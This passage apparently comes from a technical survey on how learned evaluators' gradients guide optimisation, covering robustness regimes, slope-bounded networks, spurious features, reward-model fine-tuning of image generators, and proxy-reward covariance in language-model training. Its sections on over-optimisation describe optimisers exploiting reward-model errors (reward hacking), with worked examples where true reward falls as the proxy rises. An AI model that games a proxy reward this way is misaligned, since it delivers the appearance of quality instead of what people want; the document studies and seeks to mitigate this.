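Removing g<sub>off</sub> gives an optimiser a real benefit. Suppose the evaluator E and the intended objective V agree exactly along the manifold. The parts of their gradients along it, g<sub>on</sub> and h<sub>on</sub>, are then equal. If g<sub>off</sub> is zero, the dot product that determines the effect of a step is

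g·h = g<sub>on</sub>·h<sub>on</sub> = ‖g<sub>on</sub>‖²,

which can't be negative. As long as g is not zero, the directional error is below 90° however V behaves off the manifold.

An evaluator with a large g<sub>off</sub> lacks this guarantee. If V = x₁ + x₂, a step along (1, −5) lowers V by 4 times the step size, while a step along (1, 0) raises it. This is the strongest reason not to separate controls on size cleanly from controls on direction. The guarantee requires the evaluator to match V exactly along the manifold, because a score with small, rapid waves can be accurate in value while its on-manifold gradient is wrong. Even then, the gradient's direction can be off by nearly 90° when most of V's gradient points off the manifold.

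### Measurements and three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a slope penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. This gave 128 on-manifold directions at each image. They then perturbed images along the manifold and off it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

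They also needed a reference for the gradient's direction. Ideally, this would be the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of every class at every input. Nobody has such a classifier, so they used a diffusion model's estimate of how to change an image to make it more probable. They treated the gradient and this reference as images and compared them with LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using another network's internal activations.

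| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | larger than on-manifold | large | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | smaller than on-manifold | about the same as before | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | small | small | falls steeply | falls again |

All three training methods followed this pattern. In a further test with adversarial training on small ImageNet pictures, similarity and accuracy also fell when the training was too strong.

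In the excessive regime, the penalty also flattens the score along the manifold, and it flattens some directions more than others. Suppose the intended objective is x₁ + x₂, and the features vary independently with average squares of 9 and 1. Penalised regression gives the weights 9/(9 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the gradient is 2° away from the intended direction. With λ = 10, they are 0.47 and 0.09, and the gradient is 34° away. A strong penalty makes the gradient favour the feature that varies more, even though both have equal weight in the intended objective.

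The measurements support the predicted order of events, but they are less direct evidence about angles than they appear to be. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with 128 on-manifold directions there are 2,944 off-manifold ones. The experiment compared perturbations of a fixed size, and a random perturbation is unlikely to line up with the gradient in a space with many directions. If small perturbations of equal length changed the score equally on and off the manifold, ‖g<sub>off</sub>‖² would be 2,944/128 = 23 times ‖g<sub>on</sub>‖², and the gradient would still point 78° away from the manifold. The off-manifold response would have to be at least 4.8 times smaller than the on-manifold one for the gradient to point within 45° of the manifold.

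The comparison with the diffusion model has a related weakness. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the researchers added up the gradients of all ten class scores before the softmax. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between those scores, so the labels don't directly constrain their sum. The researchers report that comparing single classes gave qualitatively the same result, which eases this concern. However, LPIPS measures whether two gradients look alike, while optimisation depends on whether the angle between them is below 90°.

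### Networks trained with an optimal-transport loss

A slope bound has a more exact effect on direction when training pushes a score against the bound. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks whose slope is at most 1 everywhere. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the training loss is

average score of class −1 − average score of class 1 + λ × average of max(0, m − yE(x)).

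The difference between the averages rewards separating the classes as far as the bound allows. The last term, called a hinge, penalises any example on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of zero.

This loss corresponds to an optimal transport problem. An optimal transport plan matches the examples of one class with those of the other to minimize the average distance between partners. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, at the best possible score, the gradient at an example lies along the straight line to its partner.

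The proof depends on the slope limit. At the optimum, the scores of two partners differ by exactly the distance between them. If they are 5 apart, the score has to change by 5 over a path of length 5. Since the slope can't exceed 1, the score must change at a rate of 1 along the whole path, so the gradient there must have length 1 and point along the path.

Both the loss and the bound are needed to determine this direction. Without the bound, scaling up a score that separates the classes would always improve the loss, so no best score would exist. The loss is needed because E and −E satisfy the bound equally well but have opposite gradients. The result also holds without the hinge.

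On ImageNet, the slope-bounded network reached 67% accuracy, compared with 75% for an unconstrained one. A version with twice as many weights reached 70%. The slope-bounded networks took three to six times as long to train. Their saliency maps agreed more closely with the ClickMe maps of human attention, scoring 0.54 for the smaller network and 0.57 for the larger. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.33, and a harmonized one, trained directly on such maps, scored 0.44. The comparison didn't include a harmonized transformer, so it doesn't show that limiting the slope works better in general than training on human attention maps.

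The maps also reflected which pixels the network used. Serrurier and colleagues replaced groups of pixels with random values and compared the fall in the score with the pixels' importance in the saliency map. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.24 for the slope-bounded network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. On a cat-versus-dog task, it was only slightly higher for the slope-bounded network, at 0.091 against 0.080.

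No experiment separates the effect of the loss from that of the slope bound, because the researchers never trained a slope-bounded network with an ordinary classification loss. The slope-bounded networks also differed from the others in their activation functions and normalisation. The closest agreement with human attention came from the setting that the theory describes least well. The proof covers two classes, while the comparison with human maps used a thousand, with a modified loss that gave the hinge a weight of 500. Following the gradient could turn a handwritten 0 into a 5 or open a closed mouth in a portrait, but Serrurier and colleagues concede that it produced no significant changes of this kind on ImageNet.

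Two other comparisons give some indirect evidence. In one task, a handwritten digit appeared beside an uninformative block. Of the 20% of pixels with the largest derivatives, 47.5% fell in the block for an ordinary network, 16.7% for an adversarially trained one and 16.8% for the slope-bounded one. Adversarial training did as well as bounding the slope, without a transport loss. On the ClickMe maps, however, the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 0.33, the same as the ordinary one. Its adversarial training may have been mild, since its accuracy was only about a point lower. Still, the result suggests that gradients can look meaningful to people without highlighting the regions people use.

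### Training for alignment and gaining robustness

If limiting sensitivity can improve a gradient's direction, training the direction might also reduce sensitivity. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by adding a cosine loss on the gradient of each class score to the classification loss. Teney and colleagues used the same kind of loss with edited examples. The cosine loss does not depend on slope, and Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained on no perturbed images. They tried four targets for the gradient. Three point from the current image towards an arbitrary image of the class, the class average or the most similar image in the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(class | image) is the gradient of log p(image | class) minus the gradient of log p(image), and a diffusion model can estimate both.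 The estimate works best at a medium noise level, because the difference between the two gradients is meaningless at low noise and unrelated to the particular image at high noise.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, before and after an attack that may change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer | Transformer, attacked |
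|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Target: one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Target: class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

Direction training gave ResNet-18 most of the robustness that adversarial training did, but reduced its accuracy more. On the transformer, direction training did better than adversarial training. Increasing the weight of the cosine term made the network more robust and made its gradients look more like the target classes.

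The split gradient shows how a loss that ignores slope can have this effect. With x₂ = 0 throughout the data, the scores x₁ − 5x₂ and x₁ both equal 1 at the point (1, 0). The first score reaches zero at a distance of 0.20 from that point, and the second at a distance of 1. Turning the gradient from (1, −5) to (1, 0) therefore forces an attacker to move the point about five times as far. Because the score still has to fit the data, the turn also cuts the slope from 5.1 to 1. Ganz and colleagues found something similar in an artificial dataset whose points all lay on a line. Training the gradient to point towards the nearest example of the other class raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%, while accuracy on unaltered points was 100% with or without this training.

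The results are weaker evidence that accurate directions are necessary. With ResNet-18, pointing every gradient at one arbitrary image per class gave 46.6%, not far below the 55.4% achieved with directions from a diffusion model. A control with random targets, like the random maps used to test HINT, would show how much of the gain comes from regularisation. Ganz and colleagues also state that earlier slope penalties do not produce perceptually aligned gradients, which conflicts with Srinivas and colleagues' measurements at intermediate penalty strengths.

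### When the training data point the wrong way

Researchers already use these gradients to change images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier adversarially so that its gradient can guide a generator towards a chosen class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful edits that change a prediction, and cites off-manifold robustness as the reason for using them. Both methods need the gradient to point towards realistic changes. Optimising for an intended objective also requires it to point towards realistic changes that serve that objective, and the data may not identify which ones do.

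Srinivas and colleagues' own theory shows why. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σ<sub>j</sub> p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

The distractor contributes the same amount to every class, and the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so its contribution cancels and an ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor. To test whether robust networks behave similarly, the researchers placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than the ordinary network was.

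But that letter was the same for every digit. The grey square in Decoy MNIST reveals the label during training, so it is part of the signal under this definition. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a robust network to ignore it.

In a simple example, the label y equals an intended feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ equals 3y in all the training data. The intended objective is V = x₁. A linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the data perfectly if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. A light slope penalty selects the smallest weights that satisfy this, (0.1, 0.3), which have a slope of 0.32 and point 72° away from the intended axis. Masking x₂ instead gives (1, 0), which has no directional error but a slope more than three times as large.

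The manifold here is the line through (1, 3). The gradient (0.1, 0.3) lies on it, so its off-manifold ratio is 0, the best possible value. The correct gradient, (1, 0), has a ratio of 0.9. If one class lies at (1, 3) and the other at (−1, −3), the optimal-transport loss would select the same wrong direction, because the line between partners also points along (1, 3).

The result depends on the scale of the spurious feature, which the table varies.

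| Scale of spurious feature | Smallest weights that fit | Slope | Directional error | Off-manifold ratio of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.00 | 6° | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.32 | 72° | 0.90 |
| 10 | (0.01, 0.10) | 0.10 | 84° | 0.99 |

All four features predict the label equally well. The penalty favours a large one because a small weight on it is enough to fit the data. In an image, scale depends on area as well as contrast. If the intended feature is one pixel and the spurious one is nine pixels of the same brightness, the smallest weights that fit the data are 0.1 on each of the ten pixels. The gradient over the nine spurious pixels then has length 0.3, as in the third row. A large coloured patch beside a small lesion would have a similar advantage.

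The earlier guarantee still holds. A plain step along (0.1, 0.3) raises V because it moves along the training data, where the score and V agree. But the step changes x₂ three times as much as x₁, so it raises V only 32% as much as a step of the same length along (1, 0). The harm is greater if the optimiser works through a generator that can change x₂ but not x₁, because the score can then rise while V doesn't improve. The score also ranks candidates wrongly when the correlation no longer holds, giving (0, 3) a score of 0.9 and (2, 0) only 0.2.

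We cannot tell from the data that this direction is wrong, because the objective −2x₁ + x₂ fits them just as well. If that were the intended objective, moving along the masked gradient (1, 0) would lower it, while moving along (0.1, 0.3) would still raise it. The slope penalty is the cautious choice when nobody knows which feature matters. A mask can do better only because a person has specified which feature matters.

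### Attack norms and imperfect correlations

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi studied this problem in linear regression with separate intended and spurious features (*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, 2022). They found that adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features when it limited the perturbation's Euclidean length or the sum of its absolute entries. When it limited the largest absolute entry, reliance increased only if the spurious features had the larger scale.

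The two-feature example shows the same pattern. A perturbation of size ε can change a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the score's weights, so each kind of training favours a different measure of slope. For each measure, the table gives the smallest weights that fit the data.

| What the attack limits | What training keeps small | Weights, spurious scale 3 | Error | Weights, spurious scale 0.5 | Error |
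|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | sum of absolute weights | (0, 0.33) | 90° | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | (0.1, 0.3) | 72° | (0.8, 0.4) | 27° |
| Sum of absolute entries | largest weight | (0.25, 0.25) | 45° | (0.67, 0.67) | 45° |

Limiting the largest entry of the attack selects only the intended feature when the spurious scale is 0.5, but only the spurious feature when the scale is 3. In the latter case, a small step along the gradient does not improve V.

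These examples assume that spurious features correlate perfectly with the labels. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines moderately biased data, where the correlation is imperfect. Training on attacks with a limited largest entry reduced reliance on spurious features in this data across a broad range of conditions. It also helped under extreme bias if the intended features were easy to learn. Limiting slope this way can therefore turn the gradient towards the intended objective as well as away from it.

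An imperfect correlation is not enough to protect an evaluator from a strong Euclidean penalty. Suppose x₁ still equals the label, whose average square is 1, but x₂ is now three times the sum of the label and independent noise of variance 0.25. Ordinary regression finds the correct weights, (1, 0). Adding λ times the squared slope turns the gradient away from them:

| λ | Weights | Directional error |
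|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.95, 0.01) | 1° |
| 0.1 | (0.67, 0.09) | 7° |
| 1 | (0.21, 0.19) | 43° |
| 10 | (0.05, 0.13) | 68° |

### Conflicts between a slope limit and a mask

Correcting the direction lowered the slope in the example with x₂ = 0, where the wrong part of the gradient pointed off the manifold and contributed nothing to the fit. In the example with x₂ = 3y, the spurious weight helped predict the label, so correcting the direction meant replacing it with a larger weight on the intended feature, which raised the slope from 0.32 to 1.

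The correction also made the evaluator easier to attack. At the training point (1, 3), the smallest change that brings the score to zero has length 3.2 with the weights (0.1, 0.3), but only length 1 with the corrected weights (1, 0). Moayeri and colleagues likewise report that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness, as long as they also hold in the test data. Ganz and colleagues found that better-aligned gradients bring more robustness, but this need not hold when the correction removes a large spurious feature.

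A slope bound of 0.5 would rule out the correct weights. Among the exactly fitting scores it allows, the one closest to the intended direction has weights (0.47, 0.18), an error of 21°. The score 0.5x₁ would satisfy both the bound and the mask, but it predicts only half of each true value, so it is unsuitable as a critic that must predict actual returns. Designers of such a critic should choose the slope limit after applying the mask, because a limit that suited the confounded version may be too tight for the corrected one.

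## Corrected gradients under continued optimisation

Annotation masks and gradient targets correct an evaluator's gradient at its training examples. An optimiser that follows the corrected gradient soon moves away from those examples, and the gradients of both the evaluator and the intended objective change along its path. How long the correction stays useful depends on how fast these gradients change.

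### The radius of a correction

Suppose the evaluator E and the intended objective V have the same gradient, of length g, at one point. Let β and β′ bound the curvature of E and V, so that over a distance d their gradients change by at most βd and β′d respectively.

1. The gradients start out equal, so at distance d they differ by at most (β + β′)d.
2. V's gradient still has length at least g − β′d.
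3. If the difference is shorter than V's gradient, the angle between the two gradients is below 90°. This holds when (β + β′)d < g − β′d.

Solving for d gives the radius g/(β + 2β′). With g = 1 and β = β′ = 0.5, following the evaluator's gradient raises V to first order anywhere within 0.67 of the starting point.

This radius is conservative. A gradient of length g that changes by at most βd can turn by at most the angle whose sine is βd/g. If we add the largest possible turns of the two gradients, the directional error at a distance of 0.67 is still at most 39°. The two turns can first add up to 90° at distance g/√(β² + β′²), which is 1.41 here. No larger radius is possible without further assumptions, because some functions that satisfy both curvature bounds have a directional error of 90° at that distance. In the table, g = 1 and β′ = 0.5, while the evaluator's curvature varies.

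| Evaluator's curvature bound β | Simple radius | Largest guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Reducing the evaluator's curvature from 5 to 0.5 keeps the corrected direction valid seven times as far. Limiting curvature therefore complements direction training. Reducing it below 0.5 helps much less, because V's own gradient changes direction and even a linear evaluator eventually points the wrong way. A ReLU network has no curvature bound, so however accurate its gradient is at the data, there is no guaranteed radius within which its direction stays valid.

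The radius depends on the evaluator's curvature relative to its slope, so rescaling the evaluator doesn't extend it. Dividing the score by ten divides both slope and curvature by ten, and the gradient's direction changes just as fast as before. A penalty that reduces the slope near the data from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the curvature at 0.5 shortens the largest guaranteed radius from 1.41 to 0.20.

An imperfect correction also reduces the largest guaranteed radius. With both rates at 0.5 and both slopes at 1, the radius is 1 for an initial error of 30° and 0.52 for an initial error of 60°.

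Designers can't calculate the radius for a real reward model, because they don't know the curvature of what people want. Distances in image space are also easy to misjudge. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, so changing each by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of 8.9.

### The gradient's path through an image generator

Fine-tuning an image generator through a reward model puts a learned gradient under sustained pressure, with thousands of updates in the longer runs. In one early method, ReFL, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained a reward model on 136,892 comparisons between images. It picked the preferred image in 65% of test pairs. (The researchers agreed with one another 71% of the time.) ReFL then updates the generator as follows:

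1. Start from noise and denoise without recording derivatives, up to a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40.
2. Take one more step with derivatives recorded, and predict the finished image directly from the result.
3. Score that image and carry the gradient back through the one recorded step to the generator's weights.
4. Alternate these updates with ordinary training on captioned images, which slows overfitting to the reward.

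The random step falls late because the reward model scored every image low during the first 15 steps, and its scores reliably separated good images from bad only after about 30 steps.

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, generates the full image and then backpropagates the gradient through the last K steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents AlignProp, which draws K at random between 0 and 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried backpropagating through all the steps every time, but within two epochs the generator produced the same image for every prompt.

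The three teams disagree about the best path. Xu and colleagues found that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, while Clark and colleagues found that it worked well. Clark and colleagues' generator raised its average score on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human comparisons, from 0.270 to 0.347 with K = 1 and to 0.350 with K = 5, but only to 0.303 with K = 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who report HPSv2 on a scale ten times larger, reached 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. Different training settings may explain the conflict. Both comparisons of K measure the score that training was raising, so they are evidence about optimisation, not image quality. In a separate human evaluation by Prabhudesai and colleagues, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to the original generator's in 79% of comparisons and to ReFL's in 71%.

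A larger K changes the direction of the gradient that reaches the weights, as well as lengthening it. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients for K above 30 were nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K = 1. The truncated gradient can still be useful at such an angle. Suppose the earlier steps contribute a vector that is perpendicular to the last step's and ten times as long. The full and truncated gradients are then 84° apart, but a small move along the truncated one still raises the score.

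Gradient clipping helps separate the two effects because it shortens any gradient above a chosen length without changing its direction. With K = 50, strict clipping improved training substantially, but the results were still worse than with short paths. With K = 1, clipping lengths from 0.001 to 1,000 gave nearly identical results. Gradient length therefore explains some of the trouble with long paths, but apparently not all of it.

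### Over-optimisation

These generators can also fail without collapsing to a single picture. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images that are hard to compress, they got an octopus with more than eight arms, covered in fine texture. A reward for matching the prompt raised the match score while the images got worse. *VARD* (2025) reports that direct backpropagation with no KL penalty ended in texture-like noise unrelated to the prompt.

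A comparison by Clark and colleagues roughly indicates how much of a gain is specific to one evaluator. They trained a generator on PickScore, another reward model learned from human choices, and scored it with HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, about a fifth of the 0.084 gain from training on HPSv2 directly, although both evaluators stand in for human preference.

Withholding an evaluator's gradient from the optimiser may slow the exploitation of the evaluator's errors, but it doesn't prevent it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that methods using reward gradients are more susceptible to reward hacking because the gradient gives the optimiser the exact changes to which the evaluator is most sensitive. In the paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the reward's gradient, also exploited a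 wide range of rewards and produced unrealistic images full of artefacts.

### Remedies that leave the reward model alone

Clark and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen generator. After training, they could multiply the adapter by a number below 1, which moves the generator back along a straight line towards its original weights. They compared remedies by training on HPSv2 and evaluating with PickScore. Scaling the adapter worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the reward model's units did not prevent collapse, and a bonus for varied images produced overly stylised ones.

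A more recent remedy changes where the optimiser takes the gradient. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score within a distance ρ of it. They approximate that minimum by stepping from the image x against its own gradient g:

lowest nearby score ≈ E(x − ρg/‖g‖).

The generator then trains on the gradient at this shifted image. A similar shift applies to the generator's weights.

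For small ρ, the shifted score is approximately E(x) − ρ‖g‖, so the method penalises the generator for making images where the evaluator is steep. It does not make the evaluator itself less steep.

This can change the gradient's direction. For example, the score x₁ + 5x₂² has gradient (1, 1) at the point (0, 0.1). With ρ = 0.1, the shifted point is (−0.07, 0.03), where the gradient is (1, 0.29). If the intended objective is x₁, the directional error falls from 45° to 16°. If people do want the x₂² term, the method's assumption that steep parts of the score are mistakes is wrong, and the shift introduces an error of 29°.

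Kim and Sim support this assumption by tracking one fine-tuning run. The drop in score over a step of ρ had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, Xu and colleagues' reward model. For small ρ that drop is the slope times ρ, so images scored lower on PickScore and ImageReward when the trained evaluator was steeper. However, any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate, which weakens the evidence that steepness caused the decline.

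The table shows their results on DrawBench, a set of test prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training used HPSv2, so the other two columns are the better check. Each arrow goes from the ordinary method's result to its result with both shifts.

| Fine-tuning method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 21.02 | −0.15 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.6 → 26.7 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.06 → 0.04 |
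| AlignProp | 25.1 → 29.6 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.03 → 0.27 |
| ReFL | 31.1 → 31.7 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.54 → 0.67 |
| DRTune | 30.6 → 31.2 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.48 → 0.54 |

Every score rises, including HPSv2, which training was already maximising. A correction that only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2 would be more likely to hold that score back, so some of the benefit may come from better optimisation. There was also little exploitation to correct, since the ordinary methods lowered PickScore in only two of the four cases, by at most 0.06, and raised ImageReward in all four. AlignProp, which had barely improved on the original generator in this reimplementation, gained the most. Only 17 people compared the images, and Kim and Sim describe that study as too small for firm conclusions.

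The shift is puzzlingly small. The best reported value of ρ was 0.01. If this is the length of the shift over the whole image, as the formula implies, a typical pixel value in a 512 × 512 image changes by about 0.00001. A shift this small could turn the gradient by 30° only if the evaluator's curvature were at least 50 times its slope, and a corrected direction would then have a radius of at most 0.02. Either the reward model's gradient does change direction over such a short distance, or the image shift hardly changes the direction and works in some other way. Measuring the angle between the two gradients would show which explanation is right.

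Other recent methods mainly limit how far the generator moves. *VARD* combines a KL penalty with a learned estimate of the final reward at each denoising step, and its images stayed closest to the original generator's as the reward rose. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) still describes using reward gradients without over-optimising as an open problem. Its method differentiates a value that penalises departure from the original generator, at noisy images from a store of earlier samples. For reinforcement learning without reward gradients, *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty for departure selectively and adapts it during training, because a uniform penalty also limits useful exploration.

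The space in which a method measures distance also matters. Some systems keep the generator fixed and use the reward gradient to search for a better initial noise vector. *MIRA* (2025) proves that two nearby noise vectors can lead to very different image distributions, and it therefore penalises movement in image space instead. A direction that is correct within some radius in image space may not stay correct after a short move in noise space, because that move can take the image outside the radius.

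| Remedy | What it does | Effect on the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | caps the length of each weight gradient | limits size |
| Truncated backpropagation | selects the denoising steps that carry the gradient | changes size and direction |
| Worst-case shift | takes the gradient at a nearby image and nearby weights | can change direction |
| KL penalty | pulls the generator towards its original outputs | limits distance and turns each step |
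| Adapter scaling | shrinks the finished weight change | limits distance |
| Early stopping | keeps an earlier version of the generator | stops early |

DRTune belongs with truncated backpropagation because, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it, it blocks the gradient at the denoising network's input and trains on a selection of steps. None of the remedies in the table adds information about what people want. Those that change the gradient's direction use the shape of the score or the structure of the generator, so they can't correct a reward model that is smooth but has learned the wrong preference.

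### Classifier guidance

Classifier guidance applies an evaluator's gradient while the generator is producing an image and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. To steer a noisy image x towards a class y, it adds a classifier's gradient, ∇log p(y | x), to the diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x). The sum is ∇log p(x | y) by Bayes' rule, applied as in Ganz and colleagues' targets. If the classifier's gradient points towards features that only raise the classifier's confidence, the image acquires those features.

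*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaces the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one that also takes the noise level as an input. On ImageNet, this improved FID, a measure of how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. Human raters also compared pairs of images made from the same class and random seed, and clearly preferred the ones guided by the robust classifier. Since each pair differed only in the guidance, this is good evidence that a better gradient improves the generated images.

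Denoising likelihood score matching, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the classifier's gradient a computed target. Add noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x of class y, and call the result x̃. The vector (x − x̃)/σ² points back towards the clean image. Its average over all the clean images of class y that could have produced x̃ is exactly ∇log p(x̃ | y). Training minimises

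‖∇log p<sub>E</sub>(y | x̃) + s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖²,

along with the usual classification loss. Here p<sub>E</sub> is the classifier's probability and s is the diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x̃). A squared loss is smallest at the average of its targets, so the best classifier has the gradient ∇log p(x̃ | y) − ∇log p(x̃), which is the one that guidance needs. For example, let one class consist of the single point 1 and the other of the point −1, equally common, with σ = 0.5. At x̃ = 0 the target for the first class is 1/0.25 = 4, and s is 0 by symmetry. The true derivative of log p(y | x̃) is also 4.

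The matching loss specifies the gradient's sign and length, whereas robust training discourages sensitivity to small changes without specifying where the gradient should point. The matching loss also trains the gradient on noisy images like those the sampler passes through, so moderate guidance doesn't have to rely on a correction learned far from the images being guided. Strong guidance can still push the image away from those seen in training. Since the target comes from the data distribution, the classifier will follow any spurious feature correlated with the class.

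### Covariance as the counterpart of the angle

Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses the reward model's score but not its gradient. Text consists of discrete tokens, and the algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely. The angle between two input gradients doesn't directly affect this process, but a similar quantity does.

Let π₀ be the starting policy, the probability the model gives to each response to a prompt. Call the reward model's score r and the true reward r\*. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy is again π₀ tilted by e<sup>r/λ</sup>. Write t = 1/λ for the strength of this tilt. As t increases, the probability of a response y changes at the rate

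π<sub>t</sub>(y) × (r(y) − average r),

where the average is taken under the current policy π<sub>t</sub>. Multiplying by r\*(y) and adding up over all responses gives

rate of change of average r\* = covariance of r\* and r under π<sub>t</sub>.

A slight tilt therefore changes the true reward by about 1/λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. This covariance is the product of their standard deviations, which correspond to the two slopes in the earlier formula for a gradient step, and their correlation, which corresponds to the cosine. Multiplying the proxy by a positive constant changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

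Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove an exact version of this result for any λ. The change in r\* is the covariance of r\* and e<sup>r/λ</sup> under the starting policy, divided by the average of e<sup>r/λ</sup> under that policy. When λ is large, e<sup>r/λ</sup> is close to 1 + r/λ, which gives the result above.

The covariance between score and true reward can be positive at the start of optimisation and turn negative later. Suppose a model can give a poor answer, a good answer or a flawed answer that the reward model overrates. Their starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, their scores are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The initial correlation between score and true reward is 0.93.

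| λ | Share of flawed answers | Average score | Average true reward | Covariance at this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 4.34 | −0.70 | −1.02 |

At λ = 5, the starting covariance predicts the true reward almost exactly. The covariance changes sign between λ = 2 and λ = 1, and further optimisation then lowers the true reward. At λ = 0.5, the true reward is far below its starting value, even though the score predicted the true reward of the starting model's answers very well.

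Designers can estimate this covariance before training, unlike the angle between gradients, by sampling responses from the starting model and having people rate them. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, estimates of the achievable gain typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. But in the example, a thousand samples would miss the flawed answer 37% of the time. Even a much larger sample would show only how the starting model behaves.

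Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how much true reward a policy loses by optimising the proxy r instead of r\*, and conclude that the loss grows with the error r − r\* and as λ falls. This holds for many errors but not all. If r = 2r\*, the error is as large as the true reward, but at the same λ the policy earns more true reward than one trained on r\*, though it also moves further from the starting model. The size of the reward error, like the length of the difference between two gradients, depends on differences in both scale and direction.

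They also prove that averaging many reward models brings the result closer to what r\* would have given, assuming the models' errors cancel on average. If all the models share a bias toward long answers, averaging preserves it.

### Turning the update when some scores are uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, analyse small updates that maximise the reward within a region around the starting policy. If the limit on the policy change d has the form dᵀHd/2 ≤ ε, the matrix H determines the direction of the update and ε determines only its length. Tightening an ordinary KL limit therefore shortens a small update without changing its direction.

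They treat the estimated reward as the true reward plus random error, and show that the best H for avoiding harm is the covariance matrix of that error. The chance of harm then depends on H only through an angle, as the effect of a gradient step does. In practice, this H penalises changes more heavily where the scores are less reliable.

For example, suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 3, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The error variance is 9 for the first estimate and 1 for the others. A limit that treats all changes alike moves the probabilities in the direction (1, −1, 0), which lowers the true reward. Weighting the limit by the variances gives (0.16, −0.58, 0.42), which raises it. No choice of ε would make the first update raise the true reward. In Banerjee and colleagues' own simulation with three options, weighting by the variances reduced the chance of ending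 up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

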